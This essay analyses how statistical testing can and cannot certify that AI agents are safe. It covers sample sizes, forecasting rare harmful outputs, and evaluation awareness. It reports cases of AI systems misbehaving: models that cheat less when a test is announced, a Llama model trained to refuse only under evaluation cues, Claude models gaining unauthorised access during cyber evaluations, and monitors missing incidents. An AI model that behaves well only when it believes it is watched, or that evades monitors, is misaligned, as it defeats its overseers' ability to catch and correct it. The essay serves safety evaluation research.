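$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-n/10{,}000}}{0.1\,e^{-n/10{,}000} + 0.9\,e^{-n/100{,}000}}.$$

The probability that a particular agent is bad falls to 5% after about 8,300 clean tests, compared with 29,956 tests under the rule of three, where the 5% has a different meaning. If the evaluators start with only 50% confidence, they need about 32,700 tests, so the method doesn't reduce the number of tests.

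The reduction in testing therefore depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Aircraft engineers can base their confidence on a design that someone wrote and checked line by line. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour that way, so 90% confidence before testing would need other strong evidence, such as the record of very similar agents.

### When tests are not independent

Only independent tests count in the rule of three. Suppose evaluators write 300 stories and reword each one 100 times, which gives 30,000 tests. If the agent always treats the different wordings of a story alike, passing every test counts as only 300 successes, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% rather than 1 in 10,000.

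Simulations by Hong and colleagues show how large this effect can be. In one, a classifier caught 70% of positive cases, and the data came in 50 strongly related clusters with about 100 positive cases in each. The true standard error was 5 percentage points, but a calculation that ignored the clusters gave 0.6. The roughly 5,000 positive cases therefore contained about as much information as 84 independent ones. In simulations like this, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters often contained the true value only 20 to 40% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the clusters contained it about 94% of the time, though they were somewhat less reliable with few clusters.

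Agent evaluations often have very few independent tasks because each one requires a realistic environment. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested a wrapper that remembers failed tool calls and stops an agent from repeating them. They wanted to know whether agents with the wrapper were at least about as successful as agents without it. They used 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They ran six variants of the experiment on the same 15 tasks, which produced 90 paired runs.

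The study set a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 in advance, on a reward between 0 and 1. The average difference was zero. If the 90 pairs were independent, the interval would run from −0.089 to +0.089. Resampling whole tasks instead, to allow for the repetition, gave an interval from −0.089 to +0.100. The study concluded that its sample was too small to certify non-inferiority.

The pooled interval alone does not justify that conclusion, because only the lower end matters when a higher reward is better, and −0.089 is just inside the margin. The better reason is that the pool mixes different agents, including one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one based on the weaker Claude Haiku 3, and a customer would use only one of them. When Shihab and colleagues analysed the six variants separately, four failed the test because their intervals were too wide. In two variants with the same Haiku configuration,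 the wrapper appeared to lower the reward by 0.133 (two tasks) in one and raise it by the same amount in the other.

Shihab and colleagues estimate that they would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks. The paired sample-size formula gives a similar answer. In one comparison with the Sonnet agent, the results with and without the wrapper differed on 5 of the 15 tasks. At that rate, a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin and one run per task needs about 206 tasks for 80% power, but the benchmark's whole retail section has only 115.

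Repeating the same tasks is still useful, because an agent can behave differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B at first looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but looked less safe once they had sampled 1,000 answers per request. Evaluators need to repeat each test as well as cover many different situations, because an agent's behavior can vary both within a situation and between situations.

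### Closeness of behaviour as a whole

So far each test has had one outcome of interest, such as whether the agent failed. A developer might want to claim more broadly that the agent's behaviour as a whole is close to the reference's. Computer scientists study this problem as distribution testing. There are k possible outputs, the reference gives each a known probability, and the tester can only draw samples from the agent. The distance between the agent's output distribution and the reference's is again the total variation distance.

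If the agent either matches the reference exactly or is far from it, the tester can tell which with on the order of √k samples, where k is the number of possible outputs. For a million possible outputs, that is about 1,000 samples, multiplied by a constant that depends on how large a difference counts as "far". The tester doesn't have to see most of the outputs. For example, if the reference gives every output equal probability, the tester can count how often the same output comes up twice, because an agent that favours some outputs will repeat itself more often.

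But a developer who claims approximate alignment expects small differences, so the tester has to separate agents that are close to the reference from agents that are far from it. Counting repeats no longer works. Suppose one agent gives a single output 1% of the time and gives the others equally often, so its distance from the reference is about 0.01. Another agent never gives half of the million outputs and gives the rest twice as often as the reference does, so its distance is 0.5. The first agent is closer to the reference, yet two of its outputs are about 50 times as likely to match as two of the second agent's.

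Valiant and Valiant proved that when the "close" limit is half the "far" limit, the tester needs on the order of k/log k samples. For a million outputs that is about 72,000, again before constants. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, filled in the range between these results. If the tester must accept agents within a distance ε₁ and reject those beyond ε₂, the number of samples is roughly

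$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\cdot\max(\rho,\,\rho^2), \qquad \text{where } \rho = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},$$

apart from constants and at most one factor of log k. When ε₁ is zero, the second term disappears and the easier problem remains. The tester can have a little tolerance without needing many more samples, but with a million outputs it is at most about 0.001. If the reference is also known only through samples, as an outsider's view of an earlier model would be, even detecting an exact match gets harder and takes on the order of k^(2/3) samples, or 10,000.

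For text, these numbers are too large to be practical. If a model writes a reply of 100 words or word fragments, choosing each from a list of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible replies, and both √k and k/log k are far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The formulas describe the hardest cases, and a model that nearly always gives one of a few replies would be easier to test. But an outsider who can only read an agent's replies has no general way to certify that its behaviour as a whole is close to the reference's.

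A developer who can calculate the probability of any reply under both models can do better. The total variation distance equals an average over the first model's replies:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right].$$

Each term is between 0 and 1, so 10,000 sampled replies to a prompt are enough to estimate the distance to within about 1 percentage point, however large k is. The estimate is useful for checking a compressed model against its original, but less useful for comparing model generations, because differences in wording also count towards the distance. It covers only the prompts the developer tried, and it cannot be used to compare an agent with a human.

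Evaluators can usually certify only the measures they choose, such as the rate of unauthorised payments or the share of tasks in which the agent asks before deleting. A measure with two outcomes has a k of 2, so the number of tests depends on the margin and the failure rate. An agent can match closely on twenty such measures and still differ greatly on one that nobody thought of.

### Choosing tests that reveal more

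Giving both agents the same scenarios reduces the number of tests needed if they tend to fail on the same ones, but it helps little with very rare failures. If neither agent fails in n scenarios, the new agent could still fail where the other succeeds in up to about 3/n of scenarios.

Evaluators can reduce the number of tests much further by concentrating on risky situations. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve irreversible actions, and it can cause a disaster only in those. If it passes 299 tests of such tasks without a failure, evaluators can show that it fails in fewer than 1% of them, or fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all tasks. Random sampling would take 29,956 tests to show the same thing. The smaller number is enough only if risky tasks make up 1% of use and the other tasks cause no disasters. If risky tasks grow to 5% of use, the bound rises to 5 in 10,000. If an ordinary-looking email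 can trigger a disaster, these tests don't cover it.

Angell and colleagues concentrate on risky replies instead of risky situations. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activity. This vector is the average difference between the model's activity on unsafe and safe examples. The copy often gives harmful replies, and they correct for this by weighting each reply by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the copy would. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful and each harmful reply has that weight, the original's estimated failure rate is 1 in 2,000.

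This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would usually contain no failures.

The added assumption is that the unsafe copy can produce every reply the original can. Angell and colleagues guarantee this formally by mixing in some of the original's behaviour. In practice, the copy also has to produce each kind of harm reasonably often. If the copy openly helps with crimes but the original's rare failures are subtle bugs slipped into code, a sample of 500 may contain none of those bugs and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change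 the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

A bolder approach is to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure the probability that the model responds to each test prompt with a particular bad behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour never occurs in testing. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

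Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If it keeps shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern as a straight line through the ten highest scores, using the scale

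$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The paper also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 for questions where no test instruction had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

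These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that customers may find new uses for it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how this forecast can go wrong. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on the rare ones, no method can forecast those failures from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, scoring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Underestimates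 are the dangerous error for safety claims because they lead to false assurance.

Software engineers once hoped to extrapolate from how quickly a program's failure rate fell as they removed bugs. Butler and Finelli discuss one program whose failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, and a straight line fitted the logarithms well. If that trend continued, the program would meet aircraft standards after 23 fixes, but just finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. They also warned that experiments can disprove such a model but can never confirm it at failure rates too low to observe. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, because testing at the scale of a real deployment would have cost too much.

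Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the agent so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the test results to forecast the deployment results, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error about threefold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method's value for the most advanced models is unknown.

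This approach adds the assumption that the risk score still measures what matters after the model has been trained to lower it. In the password game, the score covered only the first piece of the reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by reading further into 8,064 sampled replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

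## What if the agent behaves differently when it is tested?

A good drug and a useless one can look equally good in a trial if patients switch treatments, or if they are so mildly ill that nearly all of them recover anyway. Such flaws make it harder for a company to show that its new drug is better than the old one, but easier to show that it is not much worse.

A clinical trial's assay sensitivity is its ability to tell a good treatment from a bad one. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is test sensitivity, its ability to reveal a bad agent. If a non-inferiority trial compares only a new drug with an old one, trialists cannot tell from the result whether the trial was sensitive, because if patients do equally well on both drugs, either both worked or neither did. Insensitive trials are common in some fields. For example, antidepressants known to be effective often fail to beat a placebo.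 Where it is ethical, trialists can add a placebo group. If the old drug beats the placebo, they know that the trial could have exposed a useless drug.

An alignment evaluation can also be too insensitive to detect a real difference between agents. Suppose a new agent takes unauthorised actions in 10% of its real tasks and the reference agent does so in 2%, but the test scenarios are so bland that they bring out only a tenth of this misconduct. The test rates are then about 1% and 0.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. With 2,500 scenarios, the standard error of that gap is about 0.2 points, so the new agent will pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin almost every time. The 5% limit on false assurance still holds, but only for the test scenarios. In real work the gap is 8 points, four times the margin. A grader who overlooked nine in ten violations would have the same effect.

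Detectors of misconduct can be unreliable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, describes one that flagged a Minimax model at rates of 8%, 3%, 0% and 0% in four conditions. The researchers nearly dropped the model from their study because it seemed to do nothing. A second classifier then showed that the model responded 80 to 90% of the time, almost always openly. Earlier, an empty file had led the same family of detectors to wrongly flag OpenAI's o1 as scheming.

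Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI agent may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability AI researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test a thousand times would not have revealed this. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on the road.

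### Two agents with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem. An "alignment hypothesis", written θ (theta), is a full account of how an agent would behave in every possible interaction. The agent chooses action a with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z),$$

where h is the interaction so far and z is any cue that is more common in tests than in deployment, or the reverse. An agent is evaluation-aware if its choices depend on such a cue. It does not need to understand what a test is. An agent that happens to be more careful when a prompt is neatly formatted would count, provided that test prompts are neater than real ones.

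Two different hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same test results with the same probabilities. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. **Finite behavioural evaluation.** The evaluator sees only the agent's behaviour, in a limited set of situations.
2. **Conditional expressivity.** The possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on the cue.
3. **Latent divergence.** At least two of the possible agents behave identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

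No test of this kind can tell those two agents apart, because every possible transcript is equally likely from either agent. Any rule that passes or fails agents based on transcripts will therefore pass both equally often.

The assumption of latent divergence already contains most of this conclusion. A kettle that boils water every day except Sunday would pass any test carried out from Monday to Saturday. We don't worry about this with real kettles because we know how they work. The theorem shows that a badly behaved agent could pass, but not how likely such an agent is. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility. It leaves room for evidence about how developers trained the agent, what happens inside it, and how it behaves in real use. Like the kettle, an agent can pass its tests and misbehave elsewhere without being aware of anything,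 because any finite set of tests leaves some situations untested. A reliable cue makes the problem worse because it can let the agent behave differently in nearly all of its real work.

In one simulation, an agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge in the 1,000 test layouts, but are present only half the time in simulated deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

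Santos-Grueiro supports the claim that the agents look alike in tests with a non-significant difference, which on its own would not show that they behave the same, but an equivalence test also supports the claim. The agents failed 9 and 8 times, so the 90% interval for the difference in their failure rates runs from about −0.008 to +0.006 percentage points. The cue-dependent agent would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 percentage points, and after testing it would walk into lava almost half the time.

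### What the Llama experiment shows

Santos-Grueiro also built such an agent from a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It learned to answer any request with a label meaning "refuse" when its standing instructions announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when they announced deployment. On new requests it gave the right label every time, as long as the announcement used the same words as in training. A model that always refused would also have had a perfect record in the evaluation condition, so the evaluation could not have distinguished the two.

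The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning on a single graphics card can produce a model that changes its behaviour in response to a cue. It does not show that models learn to do this by accident, or that they can recognise an unannounced test. The labels were also harmless, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often a model would hide misconduct.

Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements, keeping their meaning, and the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, a drop of 84 points. Santos-Grueiro calls this drop the "policy risk gap" and interprets it as the share of cases in which the model followed a different policy. That reading is too strong, because the model had mostly lost the answer format rather than switched policy. It produced neither label in two-thirds of the cases and answered "refuse" in 959 of the other 960, whichever setting the announcement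 described. The switch depended on particular words, so an evaluator who varied the wording would quickly have noticed that something was wrong. A more capable model might recognise a test by its meaning, and rewording would not expose that.

### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

More testing usually reduces uncertainty, but it can only separate hypotheses that predict different results. Suppose evaluators are initially 80% sure that an agent is good. They give a 10% chance that it is openly bad and fails 1% of tests, and a 10% chance that it is bad but always behaves well in tests. After 1,000 clean tests, they can almost rule out the openly bad agent, which would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all. A good agent and a bad agent that always behaves well in tests would both be certain to pass, so the odds between them are still eight to one. The probability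 that the agent is bad has fallen from 20% to about 11%, and would stay at about 11% after another million clean tests.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that training improved those models, and the other is that they recognised the tests. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a recognisable test, so the evaluators need a different kind of evidence to decide between them.

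### How much to correct for recognised tests

In practice an agent may recognise some tests and miss others, which makes the problem less hopeless than in the theorem. Suppose it recognises a test with probability q and then behaves perfectly, but otherwise acts as it would in deployment, where it misbehaves at rate p. The rate in tests is then (1 − q)p. If the tests show that this rate is at most U, then

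$$p \le \frac{U}{1-q}.$$

The table applies this to a bound of 1 in 10,000. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many tests without a failure would support that bound for deployment.

| Share of tests recognised (q) | Bound for deployment | Clean tests needed for 1 in 10,000 in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | about 60,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | about 300,000 |
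| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | about 3 million |
| 1 | none | no number is enough |

The model assumes that the agent is no better at recognising tests when the scenario is dangerous than when it is dull. This is doubtful, because a scenario that offers an agent an easy chance to steal money may look more contrived than a request to tidy a spreadsheet. If the agent recognises half of all tests but 99% of the dangerous ones, the relevant recognition rate is 0.99.

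Other assumptions make the correction too harsh. An agent might misbehave less in a recognised test without behaving perfectly. If it recognises 90% of tests but only halves its misconduct in them, the bound rises by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. It might also mistake some real work for a test. If it mistook half of its real work for tests and behaved perfectly during that half, the factor of 10 would fall to 5. An agent may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. A test could then overstate the danger, or the agent could do real damage while believing it was being tested.

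A comparison with an earlier model can mislead because q may differ between the two. Suppose the reference model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and recognises half its tests, while the new agent misbehaves in 4% and recognises 80%. The measured rates will be 1% for the reference and 0.8% for the new agent. The new agent misbehaves twice as often in real tasks but looks slightly better in the test, and a larger evaluation makes it more likely to pass.

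### Do current models recognise tests, and does it matter?

Anthropic acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that a model "may behave differently if it recognizes the situation as an evaluation", citing its own studies and those of others, including OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that one of its limitations is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

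Yet some experiments find that awareness of being tested makes little difference. The LessWrong post on scheming evaluations reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in deployment, and that researchers at Google DeepMind and the organisation LASR found the same. The post includes a caveat that this result may be unreliable because its detectors performed badly. An insensitive detector would make the two conditions look alike even if the models behaved differently in them.

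*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. This model often cheated on a set of impossible coding tasks. When the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation called for honesty. The version without this training cheated at about the same rate whether or not the instructions said this. A study of ordinary models alone would therefore have found that announcing the test made no difference, even though it reduced cheating in the model the test was supposed to catch.

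The q in the formula should therefore describe a bad agent rather than the agents that evaluators have. Mowshowitz makes this point against Anthropic's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. He argues that awareness undermines the assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Evaluators also cannot measure q by counting how often a model mentions that it is in a test, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

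### Positive controls

The cheating version of Opus 4.8 can serve as a positive control, which is a sample that scientists know contains what they are looking for. They run their test on it before trusting a negative result elsewhere. Similarly, evaluators can give a model a known flaw, creating what researchers call a "model organism", and check whether people who do not know about the flaw can find it. An evaluation that cannot tell model organisms from good agents is worthless.

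Evaluators can also use a control to correct their upper bound on the failure rate. If an evaluation detects a share s of the misconduct of flawed agents, they have to raise the bound from U to U/s. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if the evaluation detects all of 20 independently made flaws, the 95% lower bound on s is 86%, but if it detects all of only four, the bound is 47%.

It is hard to make controls that resemble the real danger. A flaw that emerges by accident from months of training may be harder to find than one that was crudely installed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the company has trained misaligned models on purpose, and that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But the company did that work on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it acknowledges that Mythos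 Preview is much more capable, which limits how far the findings apply.

### Making tests look like work

Evaluators can also lower q by making tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. The limit depends on how much information the agent's surroundings carry about which setting it is in. If they carry none, the agent must behave the same way in both.

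Suppose tests and real tasks are mixed in equal numbers, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the agent sees, can sort them with accuracy a. The agent's rate of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most 2a − 1. At 55% accuracy, the rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference below 1 in 10,000, accuracy has to be below 50.005%, so realistic tests alone will not settle claims about rare disasters. Evaluators also can't be sure that they have found the best guesser, because the agent might be able to tell tests from real work even when human reviewers can't.

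Realistic tests can be dangerous. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 could affect real people because it had internet access, which is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Tests without internet access are safer, but an agent may more easily notice that it is being tested.

### Watching real use

Testing an agent on real work avoids the problem of making tests realistic, because the agent cannot then behave well only during tests. If developers release the agent to a limited group of users whose work is easy to restore, and check random samples of what it does, they can get evidence that staged tests cannot provide.

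Transcripts are useful only if someone notices what is in them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered in August while collecting material for METR.

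Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. The four serve as a small positive control, but finding them is better evidence that the search worked at all than that it found everything. Finding 4 out of 4 is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

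The monitors that check Claude's everyday work inside the company have a similar weakness. They work in two stages, and Mowshowitz reports that the second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the true alarms. Random misses may be tolerable, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still be caught, but if the misses follow a pattern, one kind of misconduct could go unseen.

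An agent can also change after its release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misaligned behaviour could spread between deployed AI systems, especially as developers let them keep memories from one task to the next. A test before release doesn't cover these later changes, so monitoring has to continue.

### Looking inside the model

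The theorem applies to evaluators who see only behaviour. Evidence about a model's internals or training could reveal a difference between two agents with identical test records. Investigators might look for internal activity that distinguishes tests from real work and check how the model behaves when they suppress it. They might also examine whether training ever rewarded the model for behaving well only under observation.

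So far, evidence from a model's internals is supplementary. As Santos-Grueiro notes, nobody has settled how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a habit that holds only in certain settings. In April, Anthropic described its work of this kind on recent models as "limited" but reassuring. Internal methods also need positive controls, because a probe that finds nothing in an aligned model may fail to detect misalignment when it is present.

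### The premise behind Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report has to deal with all of these problems. Its section on misalignment asks whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by distorting safety research. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part,

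$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it exists}) \times \text{harm if it exists} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}.$$

Anthropic cannot observe unknown misalignment, so it has to infer the probability from the lack of warning signs. This inference relies on the company's first claim, that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". These are the abilities a model would need to misbehave on purpose without the company's tests and monitoring detecting it.

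How much a clean test record should reassure us depends on how often a misaligned model would show warning signs. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that training would produce severe misalignment, and that an aligned model never shows such signs. If a misaligned model would show them 95% of the time, finding none reduces the probability of misalignment to about 0.6%. If it would show them only half the time, the probability falls to about 5%, and if it could always hide them, the probability stays at 10%. Even a 5% chance that the model can hide every sign, with a 95% detection rate otherwise, roughly doubles the probability after a clean record, from about 0.6% to about 1.1%.

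The claim that safeguards would limit the harm depends on the same premise, because most safeguards have to detect misconduct before anyone can stop it. The factors in the formula can therefore all be wrong together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many of the report's other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities.

The evidence for the premise is that the models do badly in tests of the skills that hiding would require, such as reasoning without writing down the steps and concealing what they are doing. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which tests for two kinds of reasoning that Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues consider prerequisites for scheming. A developer who shows that a model lacks a skill needed for scheming does not need to know the model's goals.

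There is some circularity here, because a model skilled at hiding could also hide that skill. Anthropic's April update partly answers this. It grants that a model might decide never to risk getting caught, in which case a clean record would not be enough evidence of alignment. But it says that models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6 are very unlikely to be able to do this without earlier, clumsier attempts that revealed the problem. This argument is reasonable if abilities improve gradually but weaker after a large jump, which is why Anthropic gave less weight to experience with older models when it assessed Mythos Preview. The August report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

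Redwood Research identifies the central inference of the April argument as the claim that the assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned. This is a claim about how sensitive the assessment is. Anthropic is rightly less confident that it would have caught misalignment confined to particular contexts. Mowshowitz points out that the model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, which would make the misalignment hard to find through testing.

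### Why the rating rose

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). The company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

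That response makes sense even if none of the models in those incidents was pursuing a hidden goal. How much a clean record shows depends on how likely Anthropic is to notice misconduct, and it had missed some that nobody was hiding. Mowshowitz adds that the review that uncovered the first three incidents began only after similar events at OpenAI. If Anthropic could overlook unconcealed break-ins for months, it is probably less likely to detect concealed ones than it had assumed. As of September, it had also not yet assessed the transcripts from the UK institute's exercise, though it planned to.

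It is hard to judge how much the risk rose. Mowshowitz notes that the ratings have no strict definitions, and he would lean towards "medium". By November the rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 was still "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

METR reviewed the August argument from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers working from a document can check whether the conclusions follow from the premise about covert capabilities. To check the premise itself, they would need access to the models so that they could plant their own flaws and see whether Anthropic's tests found them.

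## Do published claims about AI models meet this standard?

To check a claim that two models are close, an outsider needs to know the margin, how many tests the developer ran and how each model did on each test. Singh looked for these details in published claims about compressed language models. Engineers compress a model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often describe the compressed model as "near-lossless". Such claims should be easier to prove than claims about alignment because they concern capability scores, usually the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly.

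### An audit of sixteen claims

Singh gathered claims from research papers on compression methods, official model cards, and the blogs and documentation of companies whose software runs compressed models. Sixteen claims met the audit's criteria, and none came with a margin fixed in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave numbers, but only for results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

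None of the sources released item-level results, which record the questions each model got right, for the tasks in its claim, though three released them for other tasks. Singh regards the lack of these records as the most actionable finding. A developer can fix a small evaluation by adding questions, but outsiders can't run a paired test on the published evaluation without the records, which would take up only a few megabytes. If both models are public, outsiders could rerun the benchmark, at some expense.

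Five claims came with too little usable information to assess. Two of them, one in the paper on a method called LLM.int8() and one in a Meta blog post, relied on charts with no readable numbers. A third included a result on 250 questions but no result for the original model.

For the other 11, Singh asked whether the evaluation had enough questions for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. That depends on the discordance rate, which no source reported, so Singh estimated it from similar models. Ten were large enough. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions, but Singh estimated that it needed 2,010.

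Most of these developers therefore had enough data for a proper test but didn't report one. Singh doesn't say that any of the claims are false. A compressed model may be as good as its original even if nobody has shown it.

Singh's count of undersized evaluations shows how much the choice of margin matters. It went from one to five, then to four, and back to one. The higher counts came from using each source's largest reported change in score as its margin. Singh published the count of four and withdrew it ten days later, because no source had adopted its reported change as a limit.

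### Correcting the sample sizes

Singh's tables use the power formula for a one-sided test, so an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 39% more questions than they list. The table below shows the effect for a 2-point margin, assuming no true difference.

| Benchmark | Typical discordance rate | Singh's requirement | Corrected requirement | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | 198 in the "Diamond" version |
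| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 | 1,319 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 | 14,042 |

The full GSM8K test is large enough by Singh's figure but too small by the corrected one.

The correction also changes the verdict on GPTQ. Singh left that case open because the required number of questions ranged from 1,364 to 4,328 across the middle half of the discordance rates in similar models. The corrected range is about 1,890 to 6,000, so GPTQ's 1,838 questions fall just short of even the lowest requirement. At Singh's central estimate, a compressed model exactly as accurate as its original would have had about a 54% chance of passing. The other ten evaluations have enough questions at their estimated rates under either formula.

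Singh also warns that detecting a difference takes more questions than certifying closeness, but with the correct formula, certifying closeness takes about 9% more.

### The same score from different answers

Singh also compared original and compressed models on public records of their answers, which gave 1,707 pairs, each covering one task. The median discordance rate was 12%, but the median change in score was only 2.2 points, because the questions that only the compressed model got right mostly offset those that only the original got right.

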